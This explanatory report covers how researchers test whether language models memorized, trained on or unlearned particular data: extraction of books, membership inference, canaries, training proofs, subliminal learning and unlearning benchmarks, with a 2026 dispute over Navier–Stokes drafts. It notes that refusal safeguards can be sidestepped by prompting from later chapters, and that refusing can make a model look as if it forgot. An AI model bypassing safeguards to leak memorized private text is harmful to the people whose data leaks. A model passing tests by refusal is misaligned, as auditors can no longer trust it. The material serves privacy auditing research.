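| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

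These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. The book is also an extreme case, since most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorized. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a commercial model can hold an entire book while its safeguards normally keep it from reciting the text.

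### Text that appears only once

A private letter, unlike a famous novel, may occur only once in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often three openly documented models reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training passage, grouped by how many times the passage occurred in training. For passages that occurred once, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.9% per try. For passages that occurred ten times or more, it was about 45% and 48% in two of the models, though each of these figures is based on only 26 passages. In the third model, OLMo 3, it was 2.8%, so the number of copies is far from a complete explanation.

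Even a rate of 0.2% would matter to a provider that trained a model on a million letters. However, some of the passages that occurred once may have been standard wording with many near-copies elsewhere. Clinic letters also contain such wording, so the patient's own details are probably harder to extract than the overall rate suggests.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by planting texts in the training data of their own models, after removing documents that already matched those texts. The planted texts included invented biographies, book passages and test questions, and each appeared between 0 and 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. With the same number of copies, models that trained on more data memorized less. Models that trained on 100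 billion tokens answered questions from three test sets more accurately after seeing those questions only once.

Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues found no sign that the finished model had memorized texts planted only in the first quarter of training. A model given the texts only in the last quarter memorized them more than one given the same texts throughout the run. A letter among trillions of tokens of early training data is therefore much less likely to stay in the weights than one in a small fine-tuning set at the end. If a provider uses customers' conversations mainly in the later stages of training, results for web text could understate the risk.

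Experiments on single exposures can also be too small to rule out memorization. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) describes an experiment that planted series of numbers in the further training of forecasting models, under conditions that should make memorization easy. After one exposure, one of ten planted series stood out in one model and none of ten in another, and the researchers reported detecting no memorization. But with ten series, the 95% confidence intervals extend to 45% and 31%, so the true rates could be high.

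### What a successful extraction proves

Morris and colleagues object that people can get a language model to produce almost any string, so producing a training text doesn't by itself prove that the model memorized it. For example, people can include the text in a prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A model may also complete a passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) answer this objection by running the same test on similar text that the model shouldn't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, passages from Wikipedia entries dated before and after its training cutoff. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the older passages, and the comparison with newer ones put the rate for unseen text at 1.84%. About a quarter of the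 apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

A long verbatim match that passes such a comparison proves that the system has retained the text, but one correct word proves very little. If someone asks a model what the patient's neurology letter was about and it answers "epilepsy", it may have named a common reason for seeing a neurologist. The tester would have to ask the same question about many patients whose letters were never in the training data and see how often the model is right.

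Even a convincing match doesn't show where the model got the text. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete parts of one such book, but these were well-known quotations, including some from the King James Bible, which it had probably seen elsewhere. A model that recites the patient's letter has retained it, but may have learned it from a page where she posted it herself. If the assistant can also search stored files, the letter may have come from one of those instead of the weights.

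### Why a failed extraction proves little

A failed extraction may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prefixes of 800 tokens. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models trained to fill gaps in text, replacing the true beginning of a passage with other text almost eliminated extraction. The patient can supply the exact beginning of her letter, but a regulator looking for letters that nobody has reported can't.

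Tests are also limited by how many times a tester can try to extract a passage. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama's training data, with a later book by the same author. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the older book, because the model gave those passages a higher probability than any comparable passage in the newer one. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries. Some other memorized passages had probabilities close to $10^{-21}$. At a thousand tries per second, a tester would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing a given one of these passages.

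This suggests that much memorized text is safe from ordinary users, which supports non-disclosure. It does not establish non-retention, because someone with the weights can still measure the raised probabilities. Better search methods may also make some of this text extractable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) builds on beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once. According to the earlier study of books by Cooper and colleagues, such methods can often recover a passage with a probability of about 0.001 almost word for word in one attempt, while random sampling would need about a thousand attempts.

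Other measures can detect memorization when extraction finds none. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data, scored 0.97 out of 1 while the extraction rate was zero. Wei and colleagues found that one of their larger models predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after training on four copies of them, but a verbatim test showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

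Safeguards are another reason that attempts to extract memorized text from commercial models can fail. GPT-4.1 stopped reciting the Harry Potter book at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues note that it may still have memorized text beyond that point. Starting from later chapters could extract some of it. A provider could therefore improve its results on such a test by making the model refuse more often, without removing anything from the weights.

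### Knowledge and skills without the original wording

These tests look for particular words, but the patient cares mainly about the facts in her letter. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many differently worded versions of each invented biography. The models could still supply the person's details in answer to new questions, so they had learned more than a fixed string. When the training data included many copies of a biography and a tester knew only the name, the larger model revealed more after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. A provider that rewrites customers' letters before training to stop the model from reciting them might make the facts easier to retrieve.

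How much a model reveals also depends on what the questioner already knows. In the experiments with exact copies, testers who knew most of a person's details could infer the missing ones with close to 100% accuracy once the model had trained on 16 copies of the person's biography. Testers who knew only the name did much worse. A relative or employer of the patient might therefore learn more from a model than an auditor who knows nothing about her.

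A test can miss what a model has learned if it asks about it in only one direction. Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs whose participants had made-up hobbies and habits. When they gave a model a username and asked it to choose the matching description from ten, it did little better than chance. When they gave it the description and asked for the username, one model was right up to 34% of the time, for chats with 64 copies.

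Skills are even harder to trace to particular texts. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that compared the meaning of outputs and training data and found leakage that comparing strings could miss. For example, a program can do exactly what a confidential program does while every variable has a different name. A provider could also train a model on clinic letters to make it better at judging which appointments are urgent. The model might never produce a sentence or a diagnosis from the letters, and every extraction test would find nothing, but the provider would still have used them for something other than booking the patients' appointments. Measuring the effect of one patient's letter directly would require training the model again without it and comparing the two versions. For a large commercial model, only the provider could do this.

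## Audits of whether particular data were used in training

In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained a model on his unpublished drafts. Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, was working with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was collaborating with him privately. They had spent almost a year using several AI tools, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to study whether the equations of fluid motion can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. In mid-August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

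### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that blowup also happens in the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set the model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, some 10,000 agents working as a group had produced the proof. OpenAI says it realized only afterwards that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

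Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of asking about the Codex sessions, which contained all the pair's drafts. OpenAI employees told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was accusing no one.

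In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication. It said that influence through training was unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

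Both statements can be true. The second covers one person, one product and two months. It includes the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the year's work and everything Alpöge typed. OpenAI could be certain of the second statement if, for example, it had stopped collecting conversations for this model before July. A dated record of that cutoff would have been far better evidence than the assurance.

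Buckmaster drew the opposite conclusion from the training dates. In a post reproduced in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), he took the date of 28 August as an admission that OpenAI had used data from after his result. This doesn't follow, because a training run that starts on 28 August can use data from months earlier.

OpenAI's rules might have allowed it to train on the sessions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what people enter into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out. It does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about the affair, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks what it means for a lab to use data to "improve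 model performance". It could mean training directly on the text of a chat, or only using chats to choose between two versions of a model.

OpenAI said that the proofs differ significantly and that its own result on the Euler equations involves no outside force. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, and Alpöge thought it looked like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had but hadn't published.

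This similarity is weak evidence of training, because the method builds on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force. The differences are weak evidence against training, because a model could have improved at this kind of mathematics by training on the pair's sessions and then found its own proof.

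Andreas Thom, a group theorist in Dresden, had asked OpenAI a similar question in August, after its Astra system built the first known non-sofic group. The construction relied heavily on work Thom had published with Gábor Kun, and Thom had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked whether his chats had entered the training data or been accessible to Astra. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom considers the answer misleading because he thinks it addressed only direct access. He had switched off training on his chats on 29 June, but that didn't cover earlier chats, and users can't check whether the setting works. He doesn't claim to have proof. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a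 report in The Verge, reports that his main objection to OpenAI's wording is that de-identification can remove a name but not a mathematical idea.

### What would have settled the question

Complete records of what the agents read would have shown whether they saw the drafts while working on the proof. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The prompts would have shown what people told the agents, but not what the model had already learned.

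To settle whether OpenAI had trained on the drafts, an independent auditor would have needed a list of everything the model trained on. If the model started from an older model's weights, the list would also have had to include the older model's training data and anything OpenAI had computed from users' conversations. The auditor would have had to search for the drafts by their content, because de-identified records don't carry account names. Finding a draft would have proved that OpenAI had trained on it, but if the search found none, the auditor could have been only as confident that the drafts weren't used as that the list was complete.

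Establishing whether the drafts made any difference is harder. An auditor would have to retrain the model without them and rerun the agents several times, because a single attempt could succeed or fail by luck. Axios reports that solving the problem cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version of the model during the effort, so the auditor would have to recreate more than one version. A cheaper experiment would use a model whose training data all predates the project. If that model found the proof, the drafts weren't necessary, although they might still have helped the model that originally found it.

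Buckmaster and Alpöge had no such records, and they couldn't test the model because OpenAI hadn't released it. The rest of this section covers what people can establish when they can at least query a model, and what a cooperative provider could add.

### Membership inference

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how to infer whether a record was in a model's training data just by querying the model. They trained their own imitation models, so they knew which records were used to train each one, and used these models to train a program to recognize how a model's predictions differ on records from its training data. They applied this program to models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One dataset consisted of hospital discharge records, where being in the data reveals that someone was in hospital.

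For a language model, the simplest version measures how well the model predicts a text. If the text $x$ has $T$ tokens, its loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the attacker guesses that the model trained on $x$ if the loss is below some threshold. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an attack of this kind that compares a record's loss with the model's average loss on its training data. The survey also cites research that traces the success of such attacks to overfitting, which is when a model does better on its training data than on new data.

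But standard wording also has a low loss, because it is easy to predict. Stronger attacks correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checking which group the tested model resembles more.

Researchers usually score an attack by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on language models with up to 12 billion weights. None of these attacks needs a large set of reference models. In most settings they did barely better than guessing. One reason is that the models are trained on a huge number of texts, each only about once. Another is that many texts outside the training data share long phrases with texts inside it.

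The attacks might have been too weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained reference models for language models with up to a billion weights. The stronger attack worked, but its score stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. When the researchers retrained the model with different random choices, the attack's answer for the same text could change, and for many texts it was no more consistent than a coin flip. An average score of 0.7 can therefore show that a model leaks something about its training data without showing whether that data included the patient's letter.

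Audits, like extraction, work better when a model is trained on little data or on the same text many times. Morris and colleagues reported their score of 0.97 for small models trained on small datasets.

### Why a membership test can't prove training

Even a much more accurate attack would have a problem as evidence, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out. Suppose the patient wants to convince a judge that a provider trained on her letter. She has an attack that flags it. The judge will want to know how likely this was if the provider is innocent:

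$$\text{false-positive rate} = \Pr[\text{attack flags the letter} \mid \text{model trained without the letter}].$$

To measure this, she would need many models trained exactly like the provider's, except without her letter. But she doesn't know what else was in the training data, and nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model many times for a court case.

She might instead run the attack on letters written after the model's release, which the model can't have seen. If the attack flags one in a hundred of them, 1% is the false-positive rate for those letters, not necessarily for letters like hers. The newer letters differ in ways that could affect the result, such as mentioning newer drugs and later dates. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in a separate 2024 paper that this can be a serious problem. On several common test sets, simple methods that never consulted the model, such as looking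 for dates in the text, separated the "training" texts from the others better than published attacks did.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag items that were never in the training data but resemble items that were. They imagine an auditor who uses such an attack to accuse a company in court, and the company responds by showing how often the attack wrongly flags similar items. If the clinic sent nearly the same letter to 40 patients and the provider trained on 39 of the letters, an attack could easily flag the fortieth.

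*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers another defence, in which the company produces a log of training steps that lead to the same model without the disputed item. The company could forge such a log, but this is harder than researchers first thought, as the section on mathematical proofs explained.

The argument of Zhang, Das and colleagues is convincing for anyone who needs a stated error rate. Even without one, a strong result from a good attack can make it seem more likely that the data were used in training, which might be enough to justify demanding the provider's records. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction of a long passage as proof.

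### Planting a random canary

The false-positive rate is unknown because nobody can rerun history without the letter. A data owner can avoid this problem by adding something random to the data before the provider gets it. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend doing this with planted canaries.

Suppose a hospital is about to upload letters to an AI provider. It generates 1,000 random code words, picks one at random, and prints it in one letter as a reference code. It keeps the other 999 secret. When the provider releases a new model, the hospital gives the model the text preceding the code and ranks all 1,000 code words by the probability the model assigns them.

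If the model never trained on that letter or a copy of it, it has no information about the lottery. It may still strongly prefer some code words, perhaps because they look like ordinary English. But the chance that the lottery happened to pick the model's favourite is 1 in 1,000. More generally, for $N$ equally likely code words,

$$\Pr[\text{planted word ranks in the top } r \mid \text{no training on it}] = \frac{r}{N}.$$

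A code word has a 1% probability of reaching the top 10 by chance. If the hospital plants separate code words in three letters, the probability that all three reach the top 10 by chance is one in a million. These calculations need no assumptions about the model or the rest of its training data, so this test can serve as proof when ordinary membership inference can't.

The hospital must choose the scoring method in advance, since trying 50 methods and reporting the best one would make a first place much more likely. It should also be able to show that it drew the code word fairly and at the right time, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the list and the chosen word before the upload and revealing both later. If 1,000 hospitals run the test, about one can be expected to get a first place by chance, so a court should ask how many others tried.

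A top rank shows that the model trained on the code word, but the hospital must still rule out other ways the code word could have reached the model, such as a patient posting her letter online. Some services don't reveal token probabilities. The hospital could then ask the model to choose between code words, but this is usually a weaker test.

A low rank doesn't show that the provider left the letters out. Earlier experiments with planted text showed that a model may learn little from a single copy. The provider may also have removed the canary but kept everything else, since a random reference code looks like an identifier that de-identification software should delete. If OpenAI trained on de-identified versions of mathematicians' chats, the software might well have removed a code number from the chats but kept the mathematics.

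To make this less likely, the owner can hide the random choice in ordinary wording. If a letter has ten places where either of two phrases would work equally well, she can flip a coin for each place to select one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions, and can rank the versions as she would rank code words. This is a simple form of watermarking, another of the methods that Zhang, Das and colleagues endorse. The watermark should survive the removal of names and numbers, but not a complete rewrite.

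An owner with many documents can also combine weak signals. A hospital could group 2,000 similar letters into 1,000 pairs and flip a coin to decide which letter of each pair to upload. If the provider doesn't train on the uploads, the uploaded letter should have the lower loss in about 500 pairs, and the chance of 550 or more is less than 1 in 1,000. Reaching 550 would take only a slight tendency toward lower loss on the uploaded letters, far too slight to show whether any one letter was used in training.

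All of these methods require planning. Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't planted anything, as far as is known, and they couldn't add a canary to a year of drafts afterwards. Alpöge did mention that the naming in their unpublished Euler proof had inspired private puns. Had an unusual name from that proof turned up in OpenAI's, it would have looked bad for OpenAI, but nobody could have calculated the odds of a coincidence, because the pair hadn't drawn the name from a known list. (Canaries can also reveal other things a live service does with prompts, which a later section covers.)

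### Canaries with the provider's help

A provider that wants to test its own training can plant canaries on a larger scale. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use this to check claims of differential privacy. The provider prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, an auditor who doesn't know the results of the coin flips guesses which canaries were included, and she may skip those she is unsure about. If the training procedure really satisfies differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ (ignoring $\delta$), her number of correct guesses can't tend to be higher than if each guess were right with probability

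$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

For VaultGemma's $\varepsilon = 2$, this gives 88% again. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and 95 are right, she has good reason to doubt the claim, because such a result would have a probability of at most about 1.6% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Earlier audits often trained hundreds of models to reach this kind of conclusion. This one needs only one model because it runs many small experiments at once.

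If only 50 of her guesses are right, however, the claim isn't confirmed. Her canaries may have been hard to memorize, and the model may still leak a lot about other data. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of canary matters. In a small fine-tuned model, an auditor using earlier kinds of canary could detect 4.2% of the included ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper's new canaries, which use tokens that the model would hardly meet otherwise, raised this to 49.6%. But when the new canaries were used to audit a model trained with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 4, they demonstrated only a leak corresponding to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1. The gap could mean that the model is more private than the guarantee requires, or that better canaries would reveal more.

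These audits work best with an honest provider that wants to find mistakes in its own software. A deceptive provider could recognize the odd-looking canaries and leave them out of training. The auditor's guesses would then be no better than chance, and the model would appear perfectly private even if it had been trained on every customer's letters.

### Records that commit the provider to its data

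*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol with which a provider could instead prove what it trained on. The provider records its code, its training data in the order used, and the weights at regular intervals. It commits to this record by giving the verifier cryptographic fingerprints that it can't later match to a different record. It also commits to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it can't search for a convenient order afterwards. The verifier then repeats parts of the run, as in the log checks described earlier.

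Another check uses memorization. A model is usually a little better at predicting text it has just seen than text it saw long ago or never saw. If the provider claims to have trained on a batch just before saving a set of weights, the model with those weights should show this temporary advantage on that batch. If it doesn't, the provider may never have used the batch.

This check is good at exposing data that the provider listed but didn't use, whereas the patient worries that the provider used her letter without listing it. Repeating the affected part of the run without the letter should produce slightly different weights, but the forging experiments of Suliman and colleagues suggest that the difference can be too small to distinguish from the rounding errors the verifier has to tolerate. Large unlisted datasets should be much easier to detect than one letter.

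Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for this tolerance. They let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly on committed data, without showing anyone the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports such proofs for an image model with 10 million weights. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, proving the 100,000 steps of VaultGemma's training would take almost three years, and VaultGemma has a hundred times as many weights as the image model. The method therefore seems far too slow for large language models at present.

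With such a proof, a provider could also show that a file was absent from the training data. It could compute a fingerprint of every training record, sort the fingerprints, and commit to the sorted list. The patient computes the fingerprint of her letter. The provider then shows her the two entries her fingerprint would fall between and proves that they are adjacent in the list. She learns that her exact file wasn't on the list, without seeing anyone else's letter.

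This works only for the exact file. Adding one comma or replacing the patient's name with "[NAME]" gives a completely different fingerprint. To exclude altered versions, someone would have to search the contents of the training data for anything similar to the letter, and decide how similar is similar enough. The proof must also cover the training of any older model whose weights the provider started from.

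### Influence without any trace of the original

Even a search that catches every paraphrase could miss some influence. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that such text can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction. After fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls.

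The paper includes a mathematical explanation for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved from this starting point by a small amount $\Delta$. For whatever inputs the student trains on, the teacher's outputs differ from the original ones by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards imitating those outputs, measured by squared error, its weights move by about $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is then

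$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher at first, and normally moves towards it. The inputs can be about anything, including numbers. The result also helps explain why the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

The subliminal learning experiments passed on broad tendencies, such as a preference for owls. They don't show that a model could pick up a patient's diagnosis or the key step of a proof from unrelated numbers. Any effect of one customer's data on a large model would also be much weaker than the effect of an instruction to love owls. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation in the Navier–Stokes dispute, though it still has to be ruled out.

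A provider can't show that it didn't use particular data just by inspecting what went into its latest model. Suppose an older model was trained on a million clinic letters, and a newer one with the same starting weights was trained only on exercises the older one wrote. An auditor could read every exercise, find no mention of a patient, and still not know whether the letters had affected the newer model. To find out, she would also need the training records of the older model and of any model that supplied data for it.

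## Tests of whether trained-in information can be removed

If records or a canary show that a provider trained a model on the patient's letter, she may ask the provider to remove it. Unlearning methods differ in how much computation they need and how much the provider must know about where the information is.

### How the methods work

The simplest method is to retrain from the beginning without the letter. This requires finding every copy of the letter in the training data, though not locating its effects in the old weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that even with a perfect search tool, someone would still have to decide what to search for. If a man wants his photographs removed, it is unclear whether that includes family pictures or pictures with him in the background. Retraining a large model for every such request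 would also be far too expensive.

Training a separate model on each shard of the data reduces the computation needed to remove data by retraining. The best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces it further by feeding each shard to its model in slices and saving the weights after every slice. If the letter is in the sixth slice of one shard, the provider retrains only that shard's model without the letter, starting from the weights saved after the fifth slice.

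This works because the provider knows in advance which weights the letter can have affected. But with 20 shards, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the method avoids less retraining as requests accumulate. If 100 patients withdraw letters scattered at random across the shards, the chance that a given shard needs no retraining is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Bogen and colleagues add that a provider can't apply such methods to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

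Most methods for language models therefore edit the existing weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss, which makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction for the text to be forgotten. On its own this tends to ruin the model, so developers usually add ordinary training on text the model should keep, and minimize

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}.$$

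A gentler variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The provider needs a copy of the unwanted text but doesn't need to know where the model stores the information, because the calculation finds the weights that currently affect the model's predictions of that text. NPO doesn't ensure that the information is gone from the weights once the predictions have changed.

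Other methods act inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method now known as RMU. It trains the model so that text on an unwanted topic produces activations pointing in a random direction, while activations for other text stay close to the original ones. This leaves the later layers with little usable information about the topic. Choosing which layers to alter requires some knowledge of where the information passes through. *TULIP* (2026) instead identifies the layers separately for each input.

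In distillation, the provider first makes the old model stop producing the unwanted content, then trains a new network with random starting weights to imitate its outputs. The old weights aren't copied into the new network, so it doesn't matter where in them the information was stored. The method works only if the old model's outputs don't reveal the information.

### How benchmarks score forgetting

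*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting in a case where the right result is known. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, models could learn about them only from this data. The researchers fine-tuned models on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models on the same data without the authors to be forgotten.

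For each question, they calculate a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}},$$

with an adjustment for length. If a model gives the wrong answers an average of 0.2 and the correct one 0.4, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that it still prefers the truth even if it says something else when asked. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the comparison model. The final score is high if the test can't tell the two sets apart. By this standard, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective. The score is also sensitive to small choices. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that it depends heavily on which wording of the answer the tester uses.

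*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for making models with 7 billion weights forget the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. It checks whether a model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, scoring both by the overlap between the model's output and the correct text. It also uses membership inference to check whether an outsider could tell that the text was once in the training data. The other three criteria concern the provider's needs: the model should keep its other knowledge, and the method should handle large deletions and successive requests.

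Removal can fail the membership test in two ways. The model may still predict the patient's letter suspiciously well, or it may predict the letter much worse than similar letters it has never seen. The second result suggests that someone tried to remove the letter, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. Of the eight methods in *MUSE*, only one avoided severe leakage of this kind.

WMDP, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The original description lists 4,157 questions, and the version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses has about 3,700. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, although a model that knows nothing should score about 25% because each question has four options. WMDP also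 doesn't define which training texts the model should forget, so there is no model retrained without those texts to compare with.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, object that many researchers now measure only whether a model fails to give the expected answer. As with extraction tests, a model can pass by refusing every question about the patient. But it would then behave differently from a retrained model, which would not refuse and might guess correctly. Yoon, Jun and No apply the same reasoning to skills. If a model learned from clinic letters to judge which appointments are urgent, truly unlearning the letters should leave it as bad at this as a model that never saw them, which few providers would want.

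### Recovering facts that a model had supposedly forgotten

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal, under which the weights after unlearning should share no information, in the mathematical sense, with the forgotten answer. For example, if a model has to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights after unlearning should look the same as if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. This definition applies the idea behind noninterference to weights instead of outputs.

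Researchers test indirectly whether a model still holds information it has supposedly forgotten. They take a set of these facts, such as the years of historical events, and divide it at random. They retrain the model on 628 of the facts and question it about 157 others. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model's answers about the other events improve sharply, the information must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only made it accessible again.

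The tests mainly used Llama 3 8B and three removal methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining brought accuracy on the withheld facts back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70%, 88% of that is 61.6%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, about 81% of the knowledge remains.

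The results were different for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was too. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. The two methods may therefore have removed nearly everything, or at least hidden it from this test. If that held generally, a letter used in fine-tuning would be easier to remove than one used in the original training, and benchmarks like *TOFU*, which add their facts by fine-tuning, would make unlearning look more effective than it is. But Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, and another kind of test has recovered fine-tuned text.

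That test rounds the model's weights, storing each with fewer binary digits, as companies often do so that a model needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that had unlearned the texts in *MUSE*. Models trained with unlearning methods designed to protect their other abilities had kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After rounding to 4 bits per weight, the figure was 83%.

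The reason is that these methods change the weights very little. With $N$ bits, the distance between neighbouring permitted values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{largest absolute weight}}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight is 200 and unlearning has moved another weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits the permitted values are 25 apart, so both 3 and 5 round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits they are about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 5 round to different values. Rounding to 8 bits likewise had little effect in the experiments. The table gives some of the results for the Harry Potter books.

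| Model | Recitation score | Recitation score at 4 bits | Score on knowledge to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on other text | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on other text | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |
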